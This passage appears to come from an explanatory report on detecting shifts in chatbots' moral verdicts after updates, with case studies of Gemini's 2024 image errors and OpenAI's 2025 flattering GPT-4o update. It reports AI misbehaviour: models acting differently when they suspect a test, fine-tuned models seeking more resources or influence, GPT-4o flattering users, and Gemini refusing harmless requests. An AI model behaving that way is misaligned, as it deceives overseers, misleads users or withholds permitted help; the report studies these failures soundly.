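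Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, varied the wording. The replication used the same GPT-4o snapshot and added GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason first, and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, because OpenAI had retired o1-mini. GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem depended almost entirely on the prompt, with 100 trials for each version:

| Trolley prompt given to GPT-4o | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
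|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: names the problem, "Should I pull the lever?" | 14% | 17% | 48% | 21% |
| Names the problem, "Should you pull the lever?" | 38% | 59% | 3% | 0% |
| Names the problem, "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Describes the scene, "Should I pull the lever?" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 14% in the top row does not indicate a moral objection to pulling the lever, since few of the other answers were "no". Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice, "Should I…?", triggered safety refusals that hid a utilitarian default. The table supports only part of this. The prompt that describes the scene also asks "Should I pull the lever?" but drew no refusals, so asking for advice is not enough to cause them. Asking "Should you pull the lever?" removed nearly all the non-answers, but most of the replies were "no", so removing the refusals does not reveal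 one stable verdict.

The original claim about the trolley problem does not hold. With two of the wordings, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever as often as the reasoning models did, and GPT-4o-mini endorsed it 99% of the time even with the original prompt. GPT-4o-mini's answers are weak evidence, though, because it also said "yes" 91% of the time when Himmelreich reversed the wording so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. The footbridge claim partly holds. GPT-4o almost never endorsed pushing the person under any wording, whereas o3-mini did so in 71% of trials and o3 in 43% when the prompt described the scene. But GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 92%, when asked whether pushing was permissible. The models also differ in more than whether they reason, so the remaining difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models does not show that reasoning changed the verdict.

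The way researchers count non-answers can create or remove a shift. Pfeffer and colleagues left outright refusals out of their chart, which raises o1-mini's footbridge rate from 40% to 60%. Both figures are correct, but the 40% includes the refusals users receive, while the 60% covers only the cases where the model responds. On the trolley problem, GPT-4o's overall "yes" rate fell from 41.5% in the original study to 30.3% in Himmelreich's 1,000-trial replication because the model gave clear answers less often. The share of "yes" among clear answers hardly changed, from 57% to 59%.

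Dropping the non-answers can also bias the result, because the model might have answered those trials differently from the rest. With 14 "yes" answers, 17 "no" answers and 69 non-answers, the "yes" rate could have been anywhere from 14% to 83% if the model had answered "yes" or "no" every time. That range is too wide to support a claim of moral change in either direction.

Refusal rates can also shift without a new model. Himmelreich ran the original trolley prompt on 5 March 2026 and again on 14 March, with the same GPT-4o snapshot and settings, and the "yes" rate dropped from 30% to 14%. The drop is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's filters or in other software around the model, which using a fixed snapshot doesn't prevent, even through the API. Only 31 answers on 14 March were clear, too few to show that the balance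 between "yes" and "no" had changed.

Refusals can also depend on a model's settings. Huang's set included two dilemmas about a vet. With its reasoning off or low, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to rate them in at least 471 of 480 trials. With a fixed reasoning budget, it never refused. The refusals had begun between two rounds of testing, although the model's name had not changed.

### Reasoning settings

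Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the developer, or sometimes the user, chooses how much reasoning they do. An update that changes the default might therefore change verdicts without any retraining. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five model families on 100 moral scenarios, running the same model in an instant mode and a thinking mode. Verdicts flipped in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. In all five families, the ethical theory the model cited for its verdict changed more often than the verdict did.

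These effects are small, and the study could not measure them precisely. Each verdict was the majority of three answers, and in some configurations the same prompt got different answers in up to seven scenarios, so even the 9% may be partly noise. The thinking modes were also hardly comparable, since Claude averaged 33 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) and Qwen averaged 2,639. Claude's 1% is therefore weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do, although Gemini averaged 532 tokens and was just as stable.

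Reasoning can have a much larger effect when training has altered a model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, replacing a different share of the correct answers in each copy's training data with subtly harmful ones. Kaplan then asked whether the copies would take more resources or influence than their task required, which had nothing to do with medicine. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each copy's rate of declining differed from that of a copy trained only on correct advice.

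| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, anyone who tested the model with reasoning on would have concluded that the harmful training had no effect. With reasoning off, the same model declined 30 points less often. In another experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced a 21-point shift to about 5, even though the reasoning was often unfinished. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots. This appeared to hide some of the shift, but much less than real reasoning did, and the evidence for it was weaker. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning allows the developer's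 earlier safety training to take effect again.

Madur's and Kaplan's results are compatible. Madur tested models as released and found that their quick and considered verdicts mostly agreed. Kaplan tested a model after a narrow round of extra training and found that the two diverged. If an update widens the gap between a model's answers with and without reasoning, training may have changed something that the default setting hides. But Kaplan's questions were about the model's own conduct, not who was to blame in a quarrel, and the result comes from one small model. Nobody knows yet whether reasoning hides shifts as thoroughly in the much larger models most people use.

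### Chance and the smallest detectable change

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same version can give different verdicts on the same conflict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 gave different verdicts over three runs on about 4% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 on about 13%. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in the story, flipped 7.5% of verdicts across the four models, no more than repetition alone would explain. A report that an update changed 8% of a model's verdicts therefore means little unless it also states how many verdicts change between runs of the same version.

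Kaplan's null test measures noise. Each model answers every question twice, and the researcher treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different versions. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. In 40 such comparisons on the questions about resources and influence, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40, which matches the 5% error rate expected of such intervals.

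Noise limits how small a change a study can detect. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the change that a study would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. It equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection). With 30 questions in six paraphrases each, the minimum was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. With 35 harmful requests and no paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points.

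The same rule applies to the invented update that raised model A's sympathy for users. With 100 paired conflicts, the standard error of the net effect was 5.1 points, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 14 points or more. Its result, 15 points, is just above that threshold. Reliably detecting a net effect of 5 points would take about 800 conflicts.

A study also needs to show that it can detect a real change. Kaplan's training runs, which used graded shares of harmful answers, provide such a test. With reasoning off, training on 25% harmful answers lowered the score by 4.7 points, but the smallest detectable change in that comparison was 8 points, so the study could not distinguish the drop from chance. Outsiders cannot retrain a closed model in this way, but they could add a sentence to the system prompt asking for slightly more sympathy with the user and check whether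 their score changes detectably.

When a study finds no change, it should report how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan's 75% model with its reasoning on was within 3 points of the comparison model, which is far more informative than "no significant difference". That bound leaves out variation between servers, which shifted readings of a single unmodified model by up to about 3 points.

Kaplan and Huang attribute noise to different sources because they compare different things. Kaplan attributes most of it to the model's randomness and only 2 to 16% to the model that graded the answers. Huang finds that repeating a question accounts for about 10% of the variation across equivalent rating questions, and that the form of the question accounts for the rest. Kaplan puts identical questions to both versions, so any effect of wording that the versions share cancels out. It does not cancel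 if the update changed how the model reacts to the wording, as happened with the pull towards "yes" between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5. Repeating one question a thousand times gives a very precise result for that wording, but cannot show whether a different wording would have given a different result.

Averages over many topics can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change detectably, although the model's restraint about resources and influence fell by about 18 points. Similarly, an update could make a model more forgiving towards friends who let each other down and harsher towards employees without changing its average.

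### Suspicion of being tested

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and newer ones appear to do so more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema quotes figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the share was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

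*Value Leakage* (2026) tested models on a task in which a note about a donation biases their answers. Adding a line that said the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all of them. A newer version that guesses it is being evaluated without being told might therefore look less biased in a study but be no less biased with ordinary users.

The effect can also differ between neighbouring versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two versions of Claude Fable on a task that tempted them to take an illegitimate shortcut. Adding a line that identified the task as a benchmark cut the newer version's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%, but the older version's only from 57% to 53%. The gap between versions was 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. The post is explicitly tentative, and the comparison covers a single task about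 cheating, not moral advice. Still, it shows that one sentence unrelated to the temptation can double the difference between versions.

Kaplan's results are more reassuring. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests shifted no more than answers to the others, and there was no shift at all in the condition where the model most often mentioned being tested. But these results come from small models and from changes that nobody was trying to hide. For the strongest current models, researchers would do better to write conflicts the way users write them, with the irrelevant details and gaps of a real message, and to check whether announcing a test changes the verdicts.

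### A protocol for testing before and after an update

The following steps combine these precautions for someone who wants to know whether an update changed a chatbot's verdicts on conflicts like the wedding.

1. Before seeing any answers from the new version, write down the conflicts, the wordings, the analysis and the size of change that would matter. Use several hundred unpublished conflicts, many of them close calls, and group them by topic.
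2. Put each conflict in at least four forms: "Was I wrong?", "Was what I did acceptable?", a choice between neutral letters whose meanings and order vary, and an open request for advice.
3. Test the old and new versions on the same day through the same interface, together with an unchanged comparison model. Ask everything twice, with reasoning on and off where the model allows it. Record the snapshot, the settings and the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI's interface returns to identify the configuration behind each answer.
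4. Repeat a random part of the test with a line announcing an evaluation. If the line affects the two versions differently, report the results with and without it.
5. Save every answer and have one fixed grader sort them all into four groups: sides with the user, blames the user, engages without a verdict, refuses. Check a sample by hand.
6. Calculate the difference between the two identical runs of each version, the smallest detectable change, and the pulls towards words and positions.
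7. Report a changed moral verdict only if the stance moves by more than the noise, in the same direction in the yes-or-no and free-text forms, and if the shift would remain even if the non-answers had all gone against it. If only the refusals or the pulls moved, report that instead. If nothing moved, report the largest change that the test could have missed.

With 500 conflicts, four forms, two repeats and two reasoning settings, each version has to give 8,000 answers. At the price Madur paid, about $30 for 3,000 answers, the test would cost roughly $80 per version.

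## Google's 2024 correction of Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard. It renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February, as SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) recounts. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures in which Gemini got historical figures wrong. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a viral post in which Gemini, asked for a portrait of an American Founding Father, produced four men in colonial dress, none of them white. Other posts showed a female pope, a Black Viking and German soldiers of the Second World War who were Black or Asian. Some users complained that Gemini would not draw white people at all.

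On 21 February, Google conceded that Gemini's image feature was "missing the mark". The next morning, it stopped Gemini from generating images of people (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). It published an explanation on 23 February. On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the feature to return within a couple of weeks, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Google Mired in Controversy Over AI Chatbot Push* (2024).

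After six months, Google announced on 28 August that Gemini would again generate images of people, as 9to5Google (2024) reported that day. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the feature would return over the following days on a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers and in English. Gemini would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

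### The two causes Google gave

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the error in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The feature ran on Imagen 2, a model that turns text into pictures, which Google had tuned for Gemini. Raghavan says the tuning was partly meant to make requests for football players, or for a person walking a dog, return people of more than one ethnicity, because Gemini's users come from all over the world. But it made no exception for requests that "should clearly not show a range".

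A rule like this misfires when a request implies an attribute without stating it. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Overcorrection* that a word like "firewoman" contains the person's sex, while "pope" only implies it. A system that looks for stated attributes finds none in "pope" and treats the request as open to variation. To do better, it has to apply some knowledge of the Catholic Church before it varies anything.

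Even with that knowledge, it is not always clear whether a request is open or closed. Pictures of a female pope were impossible because the Catholic Church bars women from the office, but some of the other ridiculed pictures were only unlikely. The Washington Post noted that several cardinals then seen as possible successors to Pope Francis were Black men from African countries, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

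The other cause Raghavan gave was that the model had, over time, become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Faulty tuning to show a range of people explains why a user who asked for a white veterinarian got a Black one, while excessive caution probably explains why a user got a refusal instead of a picture.

Raghavan's explanation of the refusals, that the model became more cautious, has two gaps. A model becomes more cautious only when somebody changes its training, its instructions or the filters around it, and Raghavan does not say which changed or when. General caution also would not explain why requests for white people failed more often than requests for other groups, though his post gives no counts to show whether they did.

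### Did Gemini rewrite its users' prompts?

Google had not said that Gemini secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, though many people came away from the episode believing it. Raghavan's explanation mentions only "tuning", which could cover further training, written instructions or added words. Before that explanation appeared, Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, had confirmed the aim without confirming the method, writing that Google designed image generation to reflect its "global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts.

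The belief had a good precedent in DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique, applied "at the system level", for requests that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That ratio would fit a rise from 1% to 12% as well as from 8% to 96%. The announcement did not explain how the technique worked.

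Users discovered that the system was adding words to prompts by giving it unfinished sentences. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) dates the announcement to 18 July 2022 and describes a test that a Twitter user, Andy Baio, posted the same day. Baio gave DALL·E 2 only the prompt "a sign that spells". If the system was adding words to the end of prompts, those words would appear on the sign. The pictures showed people holding signs with words like "woman", "black" and "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried a similar prompt and got a picture of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). An OpenAI spokesperson then told the magazine that the system added a race and a gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

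Baio's test was informative because it could distinguish between possible mechanisms. OpenAI could have produced more pictures of Black women by retraining the model or sorting its finished pictures, but neither method would be likely to produce a sign reading "BLACK". A handful of such signs was enough to identify the mechanism, but not to show how often it operated. Offert and Phan drew a critical conclusion from this, that OpenAI had left the model unchanged and corrected the user instead.

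The evidence about Gemini is much weaker. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) said that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into prompts. It relied on the resemblance to DALL·E 2 and on someone on X who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe the process. That description is weak evidence because a chatbot can invent a plausible account of its own workings. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* presented the prompt rewriting as fact. It also attributed the refusals to the rewriting, which contradicts Raghavan's account.

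Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might have been adding terms to prompts, or generating more pictures than it displayed and moving those of people with darker skin to the front. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

Sorting explains the viral Founding Fathers pictures less well than Mitchell's other mechanism, adding words to the prompt, because sorting can only promote pictures the model has already drawn. In Mitchell's illustration, the system makes ten pictures and shows four. If one in ten of the model's Founding Fathers were not white, the chance of getting at least four such pictures out of ten, enough to fill the display, would be about 1.3%. Some users among many thousands would see that result, but it would not be common. Added words remain the most likely mechanism, though this is unconfirmed.

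### Experiments on the same kind of error

Researchers could not test Gemini once Google had paused it, but they could test whether asking other models for diversity causes historical errors. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this with DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They assembled 756 cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. A language model used Wikipedia passages to label who had been present, and two people who checked 100 of the race cases found 92.5% of the labels correct.

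The researchers asked each image model for the faces of representative participants, first with a plain prompt and then with a phrase about diversity added. In one version they asked for people "from diverse racial groups". In the other they mentioned the possibility that people of any skin colour or race could have had the role. They used a program called FairFace to sort the faces into seven racial groups, then compared the groups in each picture with the groups at the event.

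The table gives the race results for DALL·E 3. Accuracy is the share of the seven groups that a picture correctly included or left out. The last column converts the paper's measure of surplus diversity into the average number of extra groups per picture.

| Prompt given to DALL·E 3 | Accuracy | Surplus racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
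| With the phrase that anyone could have the role | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| "Diverse racial groups" plus retrieved historical facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Anyone could have the role" plus retrieved historical facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Either phrase lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by about eight points and Stable Diffusion's by three to five. The paper's headline figure is larger, a 181.66% rise in divergence from the historical record. That figure averages four relative increases for DALL·E 3, which were about 50% and 63% for race and over 300% in both cases for gender, where the starting value was very low. One line of gender results is also identical for the two models, which looks like a copying error. The race results are safer to rely on.

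Because the model and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, the added phrase is the only plausible cause of the drop. But the plain prompt may also have contained some such phrases. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI had by then built instructions about diversity into DALL·E 3, which might explain some of the surplus groups in the first row. If so, the effect is larger than the experiment shows.

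The last two rows fit Google's account of its tuning especially well. Wan and colleagues had a language model look up who took part in the event and add those facts to the prompt. The prompt still included the phrase about diversity, but accuracy was higher than with the plain prompt. Asking the language model to think step by step, without looking anything up, was less reliable. Sometimes it correctly worked out that only men had taken part in an event, then planned how to change that because the instruction asked for diversity. A system can therefore draw false history even when it has the correct facts, if its instructions don't specify when accuracy should take priority.

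The opposite problem is more common in newer tests. Friedrich and colleagues gave nine image models 60 short prompts, 100 times each. Twenty left race and gender open, such as "farmer", and forty fixed one of them, such as "pope" or "samurai". Nearly all the models, including Imagen 3, rarely varied what the prompt fixed, but showed too narrow a range of people when it left both open. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the widest range and more historical errors. When the researchers had a language model decide which attributes of each prompt to vary, Stable Diffusion 3.5 improved on both counts, so a wider range need not reduce accuracy.

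*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 only on open requests. Each model received four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times per prompt. Over 96% of the people in the 3,200 pictures were white. Google's model tended to draw women, while OpenAI's tended to draw men.

Balestri's results do not establish that Google abandoned the range of people it promised to keep for open-ended prompts. Balestri reached the models through programming interfaces, and Raghavan located the 2024 tuning in the Gemini app. The good result for Imagen 3 has the same problem. Friedrich and colleagues name Imagen 3 as the model behind the 2024 pictures, but Raghavan names Imagen 2, and Imagen 2 without the app's tuning may never have had the fault either.

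### What the correction can show

The episode is a poor natural experiment. No untuned version exists for comparison, because Gemini's image feature had the tuning from its first day. The correction also produced no pictures to compare with the old ones, because the pause, unlike a rollback, removed the behaviour along with its suspected cause. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* reports that when the magazine tried the service on the morning of the pause, Gemini replied with a stock message about improvements to come.

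The feature's return in August does not fill the gap, because Google had replaced the image model as well as revising the product around it. Comparing the faces in the Gemini app's pictures from February and September would have measured the new model and the new tuning together. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) shows how much the change of model matters. The company generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and sorted the people in them by the ten skin tones of the Monk scale. The three lightest tones accounted for 71% of the people in Imagen 2's pictures and 59% of those in Imagen 3's.

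In February, no one systematically counted how often Gemini refused to depict white people or replaced them. The evidence is screenshots, mostly from people looking for failures. Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for images of a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher and a few others, and got white people. So Gemini did not refuse or replace white people every time, but these results don't show how often it did.

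The best evidence about the cause comes from sources other than the sequence of model versions. Raghavan admitted that Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and the admission is credible because it embarrassed the company. Google's figures for Imagen 2 support it. That model put 71% of people in the lightest skin tones and nobody in the two darkest, so it would be unlikely to draw a varied set of Founding Fathers unaided. Wan and colleagues also showed that asking a model for diversity without giving it historical facts produces errors of this kind.

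Raghavan's claim that nobody wanted the errors deserves more suspicion, because a company would say this whether or not it was true, but it too has some outside support. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* notes that Meta's image generator also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, and Wan and colleagues got similar mistakes from a single careless phrase. A common technical shortcut can explain the pattern even if nobody at Google wanted to rewrite history.

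The evidence therefore supports only a fairly narrow claim about the cause. Google deliberately tuned the Gemini app to vary the people in its pictures, and because the tuning made no exception for historical requests, it caused at least some of the false images. Under the distinction drawn earlier, the historical errors were a side effect of an intended change. It remains unclear how the tuning worked, what share of pictures it spoiled, and why Gemini refused some requests for pictures of white people.

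### Is a default a moral verdict?

When someone asks Gemini for a picture of a pope without specifying whom to depict, the system uses a default. The request isn't a moral question, so whether the images belong in the same category as verdicts on wedding guests depends on how one interprets that default.

An image generator's default mix of people is arguably a verdict, because its designers have to accept some mix and the candidates for a fair one conflict. OpenAI chose the world's population. Krawczyk appealed to Google's users, who are a different population. A designer could also match the actual workforce of the user's country, in which case most nurses would be women. Google wants Imagen 3's pictures to reflect "that anyone can be a doctor or a nurse", which is a view about who should be able to do these jobs rather than who does them. Statistics can't settle which of these is fair.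 *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) observes that many methods for correcting image models build in a single notion of fair representation, and it declines to name a correct target. Balestri goes further and calls the picture itself a "normative statement" about who counts as a default person.

The objection to using this episode as evidence about moral verdicts is that a picture does not contain one. A picture of a Black firefighter contains no claim that fire brigades ought to hire more Black people, or that anyone has done wrong. The model's default shows only across hundreds of pictures, whereas one reply to the wedding guest can contain a complete verdict. A researcher also cannot reverse the question to rule out a quirk of wording, because a request for a picture of a pope has no opposite.

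Balestri's view also applies too widely. Models had lopsided defaults before anyone tuned them, because of the pictures they learned from, and Balestri explicitly avoids inferring what the developers intended. If every such imbalance were a moral statement, DALL·E 2's early pictures would count as one, even though OpenAI itself regarded their imbalance as a bias and took steps to reduce it.

When a company tunes a model's default, the output follows the company's moral judgment without stating it. The company can defend that judgment or give it up, as Krawczyk did when he defended showing a range of people as dog walkers but conceded the point for historical scenes. Gemini's images are good evidence that a company's view of fairness can affect a model's output, but only indirect evidence about where the model's moral verdicts come from.

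The refusals are somewhat closer to verdicts. Refusing a harmless request as sensitive means treating it as unacceptable, though it doesn't imply a judgment of anyone in the requested picture. Google said that treating such requests this way was a mistake.

### The text answers of the same week

Users did ask Gemini moral questions in text that weekend. On Sunday 25 February, the pollster Nate Silver posted its answer to whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had harmed society more. BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock* quotes Gemini as replying that it was not possible to say definitively. Gemini noted that Hitler's actions had led to millions of deaths and that critics had called Musk's tweets insensitive and harmful, but left the judgment to "each individual". Asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, it again said that it was difficult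 to say.

Some critics overstated these answers. Stratechery, the newsletter of the technology commentator Ben Thompson, reported that, according to Gemini, libertarians are morally equivalent to Stalin. But declining to rank two things is not the same as calling them equal. A careful test would classify the replies as engaging with the question without giving a verdict. They are still open to moral criticism, because treating the comparison as a matter of personal opinion implies that a reasonable person could answer either way.

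It is unclear how stable the answers were. BGR reports that other users got similar replies about Musk and Hitler, and the BBC's *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix* quotes a version with the words "no right or wrong answer". On Monday, The Wall Street Journal could not reproduce the replies about Hitler or Stalin, but it used Gemini Advanced, the paid version, which ran on a more powerful language model. Google might have changed something overnight, the stronger model might always have answered differently, or the replies might have differed by chance.

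Google never explained Gemini's text answers as it had explained the images. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that Gemini might not always be accurate or reliable and that the company was addressing inappropriate responses. On 27 February its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff about "problematic text and image responses". *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (Albergotti, 2024) prints the memo in full. Pichai conceded that some responses had "shown bias" and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes and more testing. The memo is good evidence that Google rejected the answers, but it doesn't explain what caused them. US Senator Lummis's office later complained in a letter that Google had made no public statement acknowledging the text problem.

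Thompson thought the answers expressed a consistent viewpoint that came from Google's corporate culture. Albergotti blamed technical errors in the guardrails around the model and thought nobody had wanted Gemini to find any equivalence between Musk and Hitler. A third possible cause is the excessive caution that Raghavan blamed for the image refusals, which might also have led Gemini to avoid taking sides on Hitler. But Raghavan was writing about images, two days before Silver's post, and tuning that varies the people in an image has no obvious effect on a written comparison.

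Outsiders could have tested part of Thompson's claim without Google's help. One user quoted by BGR reported that Gemini called a comparison of Hitler with Barack Obama "inappropriate" but one with Musk "complex". Changing only the name is a sound design, and fifty repetitions for each of a dozen public figures on the left and right would have shown whether Gemini's answers favored one side. Even a large gap would not have shown that Google's culture was the cause, since Gemini's training text, the people who rated its answers and the instructions its developers wrote could each have produced it.

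## OpenAI's 2025 reversal of the flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, found within days that it was flattering people, and restored the previous version. The episode resembles the removed-treatment design, in which researchers introduce a suspected cause and then remove it. Outsiders could compare the update with earlier versions of GPT-4o, whereas Gemini's image feature had its tuning from the first day and left them no earlier version to compare. OpenAI also explained its failure in more technical detail than Google had.

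### Two fixes in two days

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they saw that the model was not behaving as they had expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

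The prompt patch and the rollback are separate interventions, since the patch changed the model's instructions and the rollback changed the model.

| Period in 2025 | Model | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Previous version | Unpatched |
| 25 April to late on 27 April | Updated version | Unpatched |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | Updated version | Patched |
| From about 29 April | Previous version | OpenAI does not say |

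Anyone who put the same conflicts to ChatGPT on Sunday afternoon and again early on Monday could have measured the effect of the patch alone, because the model was the same. A comparison between Saturday and Wednesday might have mixed the effects of the patch and the rollback, since OpenAI may well have kept some of the new instructions. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

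The rollback itself might have offered a better comparison, because while it was under way, some users presumably still had the updated model and others already had the old one. If OpenAI switched users in an order unrelated to who they were, those hours came close to a natural experiment in the strict sense. But users had no label showing which version they were using.

Some effects of the update may have persisted after the rollback through saved memories. In its release note of 25 April, OpenAI said it had improved GPT-4o's timing in saving memories about users. The company later wrote that memory had sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

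The same release note described the new GPT-4o as more proactive and better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes". It mentioned neither flattery nor a change in how OpenAI used people's feedback. OpenAI has since conceded that the note gave too little information. OpenAI explained the flattery only after the event, so there is no earlier prediction to check its explanation against.

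### How clicks could have outweighed the old signal

OpenAI built each major update to GPT-4o by testing many small adjustments to training independently, combining them into one model, and then evaluating the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. A week after the release, OpenAI published its "early assessment" that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined.

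The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift.

Weakening the primary signal and rewarding agreeable answers have separate effects, and a hypothetical calculation shows how they add up. Suppose that, before training on scores, the model is twice as likely to flatter the wedding guest as to answer candidly. The primary signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 lower than the candid one, and the constant β, which sets how strongly the scores affect the model, is 4. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(−4 × 0.5), reducing them from 2 to about 0.27, so the model flatters the guest 21% of the time.

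Now the developer gives thumbs data 30% of the weight and the primary signal 70%. If users click thumbs-up equally often for both answers, the penalty for flattery shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35, and the model flatters 33% of the time. If users prefer the flattering answer by 0.5, the penalty shrinks to 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the model flatters 47% of the time. With these numbers, almost half of the rise would have happened with any new signal that neither rewarded nor penalized flattery. OpenAI has published neither its actual weights nor what its primary signal measures, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the real shift came from what users liked.

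OpenAI had given a simpler explanation in its first statement, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention an interaction between several changes. OpenAI also said there that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models, whereas in the later account it described the signal as an addition. Both descriptions can be true if the clicks had previously entered training in another way, but then it is unclear what was new.

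Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reconstructed the episode for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that OpenAI's teams examined the parts of the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In all three accounts, user approval is at fault, but they differ on whether it would have been enough without the other changes. The rollback cannot settle this because it removed all the changes at once. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the thumbs signal but with the other changes, and its account reports no such test.

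### The written rule against flattery

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the update came out, so the update moved the model away from the company's written guidelines. Anyone who saw ChatGPT excuse the wedding guest that weekend and assumed it was following OpenAI's rules would have been wrong. A rule against flattery cannot by itself explain more flattery, but a signal that rewards pleasing the user can. The episode helps show where the model's verdicts came from because guidelines and user approval usually encourage the same behavior, but in this case they conflicted.

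The guidelines may still have had some effect. OpenAI lists agreement with the Model Spec among the factors in its reward signals, but does not say whether it belongs to the primary signal. If it does, the rule may have been restraining the model until the new signals outweighed it. The episode shows that other influences during training can override a written rule.

OpenAI also had no deployment test for sycophancy, so its test scores could not have shown that the model was breaking the rule. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but some expert testers familiar with the Model Spec reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

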